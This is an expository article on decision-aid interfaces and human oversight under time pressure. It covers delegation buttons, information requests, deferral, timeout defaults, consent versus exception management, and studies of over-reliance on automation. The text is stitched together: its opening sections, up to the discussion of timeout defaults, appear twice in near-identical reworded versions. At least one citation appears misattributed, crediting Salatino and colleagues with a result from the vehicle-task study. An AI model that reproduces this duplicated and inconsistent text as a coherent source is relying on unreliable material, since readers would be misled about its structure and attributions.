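# Decision interfaces that let operators delegate a choice or ask for more information under time pressure

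## What can an operator do besides accept or reject the machine's advice?

In many jobs, a computer now proposes an answer and a person decides what to do with it. A ship's officer sees a suggested turn, an air traffic controller a suggested descent path, and a radiologist a marked region on a scan. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, use "operator" for the person who makes or supervises the decision through the interface. A decision aid is automation, including AI, that recommends an answer or action.

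The interface determines how an operator can respond to the machine's advice. Some interfaces allow only a yes or a no. Others also let the operator hand the decision to the machine, ask for more evidence, or postpone the decision. These extra options take time to read and consider, even when the operator doesn't use them, and people who supervise air defences, cockpits or groups of robots may have only seconds to respond.

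Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial process plants, observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator had to watch the automatic system and, if it went wrong, either call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use and it takes time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, so someone who has to step in quickly acts on very little information. Bainbridge also questioned how a human can decide which of the computer's decisions to accept if the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough.

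The usual starting point for classifying automation is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, which runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Because a single scale combines different kinds of help, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separated four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. Separate levels help describe systems such as THAAD, which the US Army uses to intercept ballistic missiles. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) rated THAAD high on the first three stages and low on the last, because a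 human kept control of the action itself.

Two screens at the same level of automation can give the operator quite different buttons, because the level describes only how much the machine does.

### One screen, twelve seconds

In the laboratory study *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people choose which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, to send to search an area. A decision aid recommended the vehicle it rated better, and people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject its advice. They were less accurate with 12 seconds.

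Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, describe a version of the task with longer time limits of 24 and 30 seconds. Each vehicle has three scores, for the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it would burn, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters on this mission, and map symbols mark conditions, such as rain, that change a score if they lie on a vehicle's path. The aid, called the Recommender, labels one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. It was right on 80% of missions. On the rest, it had left out a relevant factor or got the size of its effect wrong.

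Suppose time counts for 80% of a mission. Vehicle 1 scores 20 on time and vehicle 2 scores 24, where lower is better. Rain on vehicle 1's route adds 8, bringing its total to 28, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. The aid leaves out the rain and recommends vehicle 1 as Plan A.

The simplest screen has two buttons. Accept sends vehicle 1 and reject sends vehicle 2. This is a forced choice, because the operator cannot pass or wait. An operator who hasn't worked out an answer by the eleventh second still has to click one of them, and afterwards nobody can tell that guess from a judgement.

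A delegation option is a control that hands a decision, or a whole task, to the automation to complete. On our screen, it could be a button marked "let the system decide". Because Plan A is already showing, delegating would send the same vehicle as accepting. But the operator could delegate within two seconds and spend the remaining ten on a different mission, and the record would distinguish decisions the operator checked from those they didn't. If the aid hid its recommendation until the operator had chosen, delegating and accepting would be completely different actions.

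Delegation can also cover more than one mission, for instance every coastal search in the next hour. Automation is called adaptable if the operator decides how much the machine does, and adaptive if the system decides, perhaps by taking over missions once five are waiting. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, operators may find it hard to predict a system that switches itself on, but switching it on themselves gives them one more job. They cite an experiment with military air traffic controllers in which an aid for planning descents came on only when traffic passed a threshold. Judging by the controllers' pupils and heart rate, this reduced their workload more than having the aid on all the time.

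A different third button might read "show me more". This is an information request, a control that brings up more evidence, advice or explanation before the operator answers, but using it takes time. In the second of two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, a click at any point in the 30 seconds brought up bar charts of how the Recommender had arrived at each score. On our rainy mission, the chart for vehicle 1's time would have no rain symbol above the bar, so an operator who checked for the symbol could spot the mistake. The charts appeared at once, so the request took only as long as reading them. The researchers point out that on working equipment such information can clutter the display or load slowly. With only 12 seconds to decide, a slow chart might be useless.

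The last variation lets the operator defer, with a button for "not now" or "pass to supervisor". Bainbridge's operators already had a version of this when they called a more experienced colleague, though she noted that the colleague can't take over well either without recent practice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list flagging a case and escalating a decision as ways to intervene in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI, along with correcting an output and halting a process. They add that anyone who intervenes needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. A reject button gives the operator control, but 12 seconds may not be enough time to see that something is wrong.

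### What silence means

All four screens need a timeout default, which is what the system does if the operator has not answered when time runs out. The system could park both vehicles, send Plan A, or pass the mission up the chain of command.

The choice of default is closely tied to the distinction aviation researchers draw between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation acts only if the operator approves, so on our screen no vehicle goes if the operator doesn't answer. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator vetoes, so vehicle 1 goes into the rain if the operator doesn't answer. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early adaptive systems leave authority with the operator, and they count both arrangements as doing so. I think management by exception gives a busy operator much weaker authority,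 because the operator has to act to stop the machine.

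## What can an operator do besides accept or reject the machine's advice?

In many jobs, a computer now recommends an answer or an action and a person decides what to do with it. A ship's officer sees a suggested turn, an air traffic controller a suggested descent path, and a radiologist a marked region on a scan. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, use the term "operator" for the person who makes or supervises the decision through the interface. A decision aid is the automation, including AI, that makes the recommendation.

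The interface determines how an operator can respond to the machine's advice. Some interfaces accept only a yes or a no. Others also let the operator hand the decision to the machine, ask for more evidence, or leave the matter open for now. Even options the operator doesn't use take time to read and consider, and people who supervise air defences, cockpits or groups of robots may have only seconds.

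Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mostly about industrial process plants, observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. In practice, operators had to watch the automatic system and, if it went wrong, either call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use and it takes time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Someone who has to step in quickly therefore acts on very little information. Bainbridge also asked how a human can decide which of the computer's decisions to accept if the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough.

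By then, engineers had begun to rate automation on a scale. The usual starting point is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. A single scale, though, groups together rather different kinds of help. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave a separate level to each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, shows why rating the stages separately helps. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it as highly automated up to and including the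 choice of action, with a human in control of carrying the action out.

Two interfaces at the same level of automation can give the operator quite different options, because the level describes only how much the machine does.

### One screen, twelve seconds

Operators are under time pressure when they have less time to decide than they would take if free to choose. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, should search an area. A decision aid recommended the vehicle it rated better, and participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. They were less accurate with 12 seconds.

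*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the task with longer time limits of 24 and 30 seconds. Each vehicle has scores for the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it would burn, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters on this mission, and symbols on the map mark things like rain that change a score if they lie on a vehicle's path. The aid, called the Recommender, labels one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. It was right on 80% of missions. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant factor or got the size of its effect wrong.

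Suppose time counts for 80% of a mission. Vehicle 1 scores 20 on time and vehicle 2 scores 24, where lower is better. Rain on vehicle 1's route adds 8 to its score, so vehicle 2 is the better choice, by 24 to 28. The aid leaves out the rain and recommends vehicle 1 as Plan A.

The simplest interface offers a forced choice between two buttons. Accept sends vehicle 1 and reject sends vehicle 2, with no option to pass or wait. An operator who has worked out nothing by the eleventh second still has to click one, and afterwards nobody can tell that guess from a judgement.

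The screen could also include a button marked "let the system decide". This is a delegation option, a control that hands a decision or a whole task to the automation. Plan A is already showing on our screen, so delegating sends the same vehicle as accepting would. But the operator can delegate almost at once and spend the remaining seconds on a different mission, and the record then distinguishes plans accepted as checked from plans delegated without checking. If the aid hid its recommendation until the operator had chosen, delegating and accepting would be completely different actions.

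An operator can also delegate several missions at once, such as every coastal search in the next hour. Automation is called adaptable when the operator decides how much the machine does, and adaptive when the system decides, perhaps by taking over missions once five are waiting. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that operators may find adaptive automation hard to predict, while adaptable automation gives them the extra job of switching it on. They cite an experiment with military air traffic controllers in which an aid for planning descents came on only when traffic passed a threshold. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rate suggested that this reduced their workload more than having the aid on all the time.

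The third button might instead read "show me more". This is an information request, a control that brings up more evidence, advice or explanation before the operator answers, but takes time to use. Tatasciore and colleagues included one in the second of their two experiments, where a click at any point in the 30 seconds brought up bar charts of how the Recommender had arrived at each score. On our rainy mission, the chart for vehicle 1's time would have no rain symbol above the bar, so an operator who looked for the symbol could spot the mistake. The charts appeared without delay, so the only time they took was the time to read them. The researchers point out that on working equipment such information can clutter the display or take a while to load, and a slow chart might be useless to an operator who has only 12 seconds.

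The remaining variation has a button for deferral, which means leaving the choice for later ("not now") or passing it to another person ("pass to supervisor"). Bainbridge's operators could already defer by calling a more experienced colleague, but she noted that the colleague can't take over well either without recent practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, lists flagging a case and escalating a decision among the ways to intervene, along with correcting an output and halting a process. It adds that anyone who intervenes needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. A reject button gives the operator control, but 12 seconds may not be enough time to understand the problem.

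### What silence means

All of these screens need a timeout default, a rule for what the system does if the operator has not answered before time runs out. The system could park both vehicles, send Plan A, or pass the mission to someone more senior.

Aviation research distinguishes two approaches that differ in their default. Under management by consent, the automation acts only if the operator approves, so on our screen no vehicle goes without an answer. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator vetoes, so without an answer vehicle 1 goes into the rain. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early adaptive systems leave authority with the operator. They count a system as doing so whether it asks permission to start or announces that it will start unless the operator overrides it. But a veto surely gives a busy operator less authority, because the operator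 has to act to stop the machine.

*Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who mostly said they preferred management by consent, mainly for reasons of control. They leaned towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not very critical. The pilots answered a questionnaire without time pressure, so the results show what they think they would want in a hurry.

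### Diagnosis and recommendation

Some aids only describe the situation, while others also recommend an action. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), a study of advice to ship navigators, calls this difference the degree of automation, which is higher for aids that recommend an action. With our two vehicles, a purely diagnostic aid would only show the scores after correcting for weather, whereas the Recommender names a vehicle.

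The form of the advice matters most when the advice is wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues, in which people chose an enemy target and a friendly unit to engage it. One display listed the possible pairings, with details such as distances, and left the decision to the operator. The others ranked the pairings, showed the top three, or showed only the best one, and their advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the advice was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did and led to faster decisions. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with every kind of recommendation but not with the list. The fall was larger with the 80% aid than with the 60% one, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute to people no longer checking an aid that rarely errs. They mention no deadline for this experiment,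 so it doesn't show how time pressure affects these results.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the vehicle task with and without recommendations on 142 students, allowing 60 seconds a mission, five times what our operator gets. With recommendations, the students chose faster and more accurately, but they were worse at telling whether the system's charts were accurate. That weaker checking is awkward for an information request, because on our screen the operator sees the recommendation before asking for the evidence.

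### What to count

Reliance means acting on the automation's output or letting it act. Over-reliance is relying on the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Many papers call these misuse and disuse. Automation bias refers to the errors that result from over-reliance. The operator may follow wrong advice, such as a mistaken recommendation to send vehicle 1, or miss something the aid failed to flag, such as a blocked route.

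How often the operator agrees with the aid is a poor measure, though an obvious one. For example, three hypothetical operators might each handle 100 missions with an aid that is right on 80 of them.

| | Accepts right advice (of 80) | Accepts wrong advice (of 20) | Agrees with the aid (of 100) | Sends the better vehicle (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Operator B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
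| Operator C | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

A and B both agree with the aid 80 times, which matches its reliability exactly. This match doesn't show good judgement, because B accepts four in five recommendations whether or not they are any good. B would have done better to accept everything, like C.

Detecting over-reliance requires two rates. Correct acceptance is the share of right advice that operators accept, and correct rejection is the share of wrong advice that they reject. These rates are 95% and 80% for A, 80% and 20% for B, and 100% and 0% for C. Because wrong advice is rare, over-reliance can lower correct rejection while barely changing the agreement figure.

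Tatasciore and colleagues also boil the two rates down with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad (written *d′*) from a general leaning towards yes (written *c*). If *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, *H* is the share of right advice accepted and *F* the share of wrong advice accepted, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

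Operator A's *d′* is about 2.5 and operator B's is exactly 0. Their values of *c* are about −0.4 and −0.8. Both values are negative because the operators lean towards agreeing with the aid, which is reasonable enough when the aid is usually right.

Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier ship-steering experiment in which people followed an aid's advice 71% of the time, although it was correct 87% of the time. They followed its advice to turn right 89% of the time but its advice to turn left only 63% of the time, because turning left broke a rule of navigation. Much of the refusal therefore had little to do with whether the aid was correct, so the gap between 71% and 87% is not simply a measure of under-reliance.

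Decision time runs from the start of the choice to the answer, including any time spent reading after an information request. Some researchers, such as Tatasciore and colleagues, count only correct decisions.

The last measure is how often operators use each option. In the two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants asked for the fuller display on 39% and 43% of missions. Individual habits varied widely. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked and 12 asked every time. These rates also do not show whether people asked on the right missions. That depends partly on self-assessment, or how well a person can tell which of their own answers are likely to be right.

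Extra options also make accuracy harder to measure. Suppose an operator receives 100 missions, answers 60 and gets 57 right, delegates 30 to the aid, which gets 22 right, and defers the other 10. Accuracy is 95% on the missions the operator answered, but 79% of all 100 missions had the better vehicle on its way when time ran out.

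## What does a deadline do when the operator can only accept or reject?

An option to delegate or ask for more information is worth adding only if people do better with it than with accept and reject buttons alone, so we need to know how they do with just those two. In the experiments below, people always received a recommendation, either at the start or straight after giving their own answer. They couldn't delegate, ask for anything or postpone the decision. Most of the researchers varied how much time people had and measured the effect on accuracy and reliance.

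Under time pressure, people relied on the aid more in some experiments and about the same in others, and a deadline reduced accuracy a lot in one task but very little in another. These differences depend largely on how often the aid is right and which part of the decision the deadline cuts short.

### How people save time

Suppose the operator of our vehicle screen normally takes 25 seconds to read both sets of scores, apply the percentages, look for rain on the map, and compare their own answer with Plan A. With only 12 seconds, they can go through every step faster, ignore some of the information (perhaps the fuel score or the map), or switch to a simpler rule, such as "accept Plan A unless it looks odd".

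Under a deadline, operators may work faster, attend to less information, or switch to a simpler rule, and any of these could raise or lower their reliance on the aid. Hurried arithmetic goes wrong more often, which gives the operator a good reason to prefer the aid's answer, but a hurried operator may also not have time to read the advice. Attending to less information raises reliance if the operator ignores the map and reads the recommendation, and lowers it if they ignore the recommendation. A simpler rule might be "do what the aid says" or "do what I usually do".

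Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found signs of all three responses. They had 45 novices look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second and then went grey, and participants uncovered it a patch at a time by moving a small window with the mouse. The researchers could therefore record how much of each bag people looked at, and how quickly. For half of the 240 bags, an aid labelled the bag safe or dangerous before the search began. It was right 85% of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms.

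People with 5 seconds worked faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second compared with 11.3% for people with 10 seconds. They also looked at less, because they gave up sooner on bags without a weapon. And they seem to have used a simpler rule. When there was a weapon, it was in the same quarter of the image 70% of the time. People with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, while people with 10 seconds found weapons just as reliably in the other three quarters.

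Overall accuracy fell from 90.4% with 10 seconds to 83.7% with 5, mainly because people missed more weapons. The timeout default may have contributed, since participants knew that any bag they didn't answer in time would count as safe, even if it held a weapon.

The shorter limit did not make people rely more on the aid. People did slightly worse with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and Rieger and colleagues suggest that it was sensible not to rely on it too much. I doubt this holds for the people with 5 seconds. Sensitivity, a close relative of the *d′* in the previous section, was 2.59 for the aid alone, 2.81 for people with 10 seconds, and 1.96 for people with 5 seconds. The people with 10 seconds therefore had little to gain from the aid, but those with 5 seconds could have told dangerous bags from safe ones better by following it.

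People can also attend to less by using only one source of information at a time. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, asked people to judge lengths quickly with a reliable but imperfect aid available. People seemed to use either the aid or their own eyes on each trial, and probably alternated between the two. The experiment called for speed but did not compare time limits. If operators behave this way, catching a mistake depends partly on whether they happen to look at the evidence for that decision.

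Reading advice also takes time, and poor advice may not be worth that time. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students had up to 2 seconds on every trial to classify a shape. They answered more slowly with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid. With an aid that was right 82% of the time, their speed did not differ significantly from working alone. The analysis excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid misled them on difficult shapes, and they may well have been the ones who relied on it most.

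### One clock for the whole decision

On our vehicle screen, the operator has 12 seconds in total to work out an answer, read the advice and decide between them. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, the 12-second limit lowered people's accuracy and raised the workload they reported. The experiment also varied transparency, or how much of the reasoning behind the advice the screen shows. With more transparency, people used the aid more accurately, trusted it more and found it easier to use, but the added transparency did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft take this as a sign that time pressure affects how people process the extra information.

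Extra information doesn't always slow people down. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that more transparency improved accuracy and made correct decisions faster. An explanation can save the operator from working something out. The problem seems to be that a tight deadline takes time from operators whether their explanations are good or poor.

In an earlier pair of experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each luggage X-ray. Some participants searched without an aid, and others had a highly reliable or a less reliable one. Later papers describe the results differently. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that time pressure affected performance with or without an aid, and that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Zhang and colleagues report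 that the aid reduced some of the harm from time pressure, but that people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite the experiments as a case of people relying less on automation when time is short.

Some of these findings are more compatible than they seem, because a deadline could worsen both under-reliance and over-reliance in the same operator. Operator B in the previous section's table rejected 16 pieces of correct advice and accepted 16 pieces of wrong advice in one session.

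A deadline can also correct under-reliance. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better. Rieger and colleagues did not see this in their own study. They think the reason may be that earlier experiments set much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid.

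Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play the part of a drone pilot and decide whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. They made some decisions alone and others with an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. If they didn't answer in time, the next scenario began.

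The hypothesis was that people would over-rely on the AI under time pressure. Only the type of scenario had a reported effect on how often people attacked. Participants attacked 96% of the time when an attack was clearly justified, 2% of the time when it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the time in moral dilemmas. These figures are weak evidence about over-reliance, because the paper does not separate the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

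Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter time limit, and also when they decided with AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. It was 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 with AI. They still felt largely responsible for what they had done.

### Advice before or after a first answer

One way to keep the advice from replacing the operator's judgement is to withhold it until they have given an answer. This takes longer, so a deadline ought to make it less attractive. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens, using a list of each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best (scoring 1), another was acceptable (0.5) and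 the rest were wrong (0). The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

Some players saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A smaller group had no AI. Players under time pressure saw a timer set to the recommended 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, but they could keep going. Players without a timer also had a fixed session and a bonus for the best performer, so they may have felt some pressure too.

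In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, which was not a significant difference. The comparison was confounded, though, because people who had already worked with a timer kept their hurried habits after it was removed.

In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers or without them. Over-reliance here means the share of wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that the player's final answer matched.

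| | Score, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after an answer | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

Without a timer, showing the AI's advice before or after players gave their own answer made no significant difference on any measure. With a timer, showing the advice first saved 14 seconds per alien and led to similar scores, but players followed considerably more of the AI's bad recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues explain this with anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information one sees and adjust away from it. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner, so they end up closer to whichever came first, the advice or their own answer.

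Some of the rise in over-reliance may come from players' own mistakes. A player who would have chosen the wrong medicine anyway counts as over-relying if the AI chose it too. Players without AI scored much lower with a timer than without one, so hurried players probably made more mistakes of their own, and some of these would have matched the AI's.

Players who over-relied on advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues split the players into two equal groups by over-reliance and looked at those who had received a mixture of advice first, advice after and no advice, all with a timer. On hard puzzles, the more over-reliant group scored about 55% with advice first and 70% with advice after. The less over-reliant group scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. This exploratory analysis suggests that making everybody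 answer first would slow down people who don't need it.

The effect of a deadline also depends on which stage it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it, perhaps because keeping their first answer was quickest.

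*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person, as passport officers do. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They answered once, saw whether a facial recognition system had answered "same" or "different", and answered again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

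The system helped in every condition, especially when people had seen the faces only briefly. Hua and colleagues' averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10 seconds. Final answers were right 77.6% and 79.8% of the time, so the system narrowed the accuracy gap between short and long looks from about five points to about two. All of these figures are well below the 92.3% that people would have scored by accepting everything.

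Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look. In one sense this is greater reliance, the term used in the paper's title. But first answers were also wrong more often after the shorter look, about 37% of the time against 32%, so the system disagreed with people more often. The two increases are roughly in proportion, so people don't seem to have become much more willing to give way to the system, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

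On the pairs the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44% of first-answer accuracy with a 2-second limit and 31% with a 10-second limit. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant, but there were only two such pairs for each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People's confidence seems to have mattered more. When the system was right, they switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had felt sure. When it was wrong, the figures were 33% and 7%.

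Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 professionals who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the others.

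Working alone, the experts missed the true value by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 points with it. With AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points. The AI seems to have prevented much of the harm from the countdown, although the analysis did not find that the AI's benefit depended significantly on time pressure.

The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test. They counted cases where an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but moved to the wrong side after a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, but the final estimates in these cases were 27.8 points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but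 no more frequent.

I put little weight on the difference in severity. There were only 19 cases in each group, the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The AI also may not have caused all 38 changes, since an expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross the threshold without AI help.

The same study has better evidence that time pressure increased the pull of the AI's estimates. If *I* is the expert's own first estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the final one, the researchers measured reliance as

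|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

A reliance score of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its estimate. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a significant increase. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Under time pressure, the experts moved their estimates a little closer to the AI's, whether or not the AI was right. Such a small shift will rarely move an estimate across a decision threshold, which may be why the number of wrong decisions did not change. An operator who can only accept or reject can't move part of the way toward the AI's answer, so time pressure might reverse a few decisions and have no visible effect on most.

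### Why a deadline can help with one aid and hurt with another

Taken together, these results suggest that a good aid protects accuracy under time pressure, but people may catch fewer of its mistakes. Both can happen at once because right advice and wrong advice contribute to accuracy in different proportions. If *r* is the share of advice that is right, and the operator has two options, then

accuracy = *r* × correct acceptance + (1 − *r*) × correct rejection.

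Suppose a deadline makes an operator more inclined to say yes, so that they accept correct advice 95% of the time instead of 85%, and reject wrong advice 40% of the time instead of 60%. Accuracy then rises from 83.75% to 92.25% with an aid that is right 95% of the time, but falls from 75% to 73% with an aid that is right 60% of the time. At these rates, the deadline improves accuracy whenever the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time, even though the operator catches fewer of its mistakes.

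Average accuracy can therefore rise while supervision gets worse. With the 95% aid, the operator makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them are the aid's mistakes, which the operator was there to catch. If the aid's rare mistakes are also the serious ones, such as missing a weapon in a bag, average accuracy is the wrong measure.

A deadline doesn't always make operators more inclined to accept advice, however. It can also lead them to reject right advice because their own hurried work gave a different answer. They then accept right advice less often and reject wrong advice less often, so accuracy drops however good the aid is.

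The evidence that people catch fewer mistakes under time pressure is mixed. Over-reliance rose clearly in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, at least when the advice came first. Salatino and colleagues report that people in the vehicle study also detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds. The face-matching results were in the same direction but not significant, and the pathologists gave in to wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown.

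The answer remains uncertain partly because a very reliable aid makes few mistakes, which gives researchers few chances to test how people handle them. Hua and colleagues had six wrong answers in 78 pairs. They suggest using many more pairs, which would allow more mistakes without making the system less accurate.

### Agreeing with an answer or choosing one

In one forced-choice format, the screen shows the recommendation and the operator picks vehicle 1 or vehicle 2. In the other, the operator agrees or disagrees with Plan A. Both formats offer the same two outcomes, but the operator answers a different question in each.

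In *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, Mahoney and Houpt (2019) compared these formats in a simple task presented as factory quality control. Students judged whether a bar was short, and therefore acceptable, or long. They chose short or long without an aid, made the same choice with an aid, and pressed agree or disagree with the aid's judgment. The aid was right either 95% or 80% of the time. The task called for quick answers but set no deadline, so the results show how fast people chose to go.

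| Aid and task | Choosing directly | Agreeing or disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% aid, easy | 669 ms, 91.4% correct | 657 ms, 93.0% correct |
| 95% aid, hard | 693 ms, 86.5% correct | 657 ms, 89.3% correct |
| 80% aid, easy | 657 ms, 85.3% correct | 811 ms, 82.7% correct |
| 80% aid, hard | 692 ms, 78.7% correct | 834 ms, 77.5% correct |

With the better aid, agreeing or disagreeing was slightly faster and more accurate. With the weaker aid, agreeing or disagreeing took over a fifth longer and was slightly less accurate. On easy bars, people who agreed or disagreed with the weaker aid did worse than people with no aid, who were right 84.8% of the time.

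Mahoney and Houpt had expected something like this. An operator who has to agree or disagree needs to form their own answer and then compare it with the aid's, whereas an operator who chooses directly can skip the comparison. But if the aid is nearly always right, an operator asked to agree or disagree can save time by agreeing without looking. Some students seem to have done this. With the better aid, response times for agreeing or disagreeing fell into two clusters, because some people agreed very quickly whatever the aid recommended, while others took about as long as they did when choosing for themselves.

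The study also fitted a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a boundary. A higher boundary means that the person waits for more evidence before answering. With the 95% aid, the boundary was about 800 for choosing directly and 680 for agreeing or disagreeing. With the 80% aid, the boundaries were about 755 and 790, respectively. People therefore needed the least evidence when they only had to agree or disagree with the more reliable aid.

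Management by consent usually asks the operator to agree rather than to choose. Mahoney and Houpt's results offer one possible reason why the airline pilots surveyed in the previous section leaned away from it when short of time, since checking a proposal properly takes longer if the system is often wrong. A fraction of a second hardly matters in a cockpit, but judging a proposed change of route involves far more than comparing the length of a bar, and could take correspondingly longer. Under a firm deadline, people would probably skip the comparison, and pressing "agree" would then be weak evidence that anyone had checked the plan.

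## When is it worth delegating or asking, and when is it better to answer at once?

An operator with only accept and reject buttons can save time only by checking less. Adding options to delegate or request information also lets the operator choose how to divide time between missions, spending ten seconds on one and none on the next. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, compares such options by their expected loss, which is the average loss each would produce over many similar cases.

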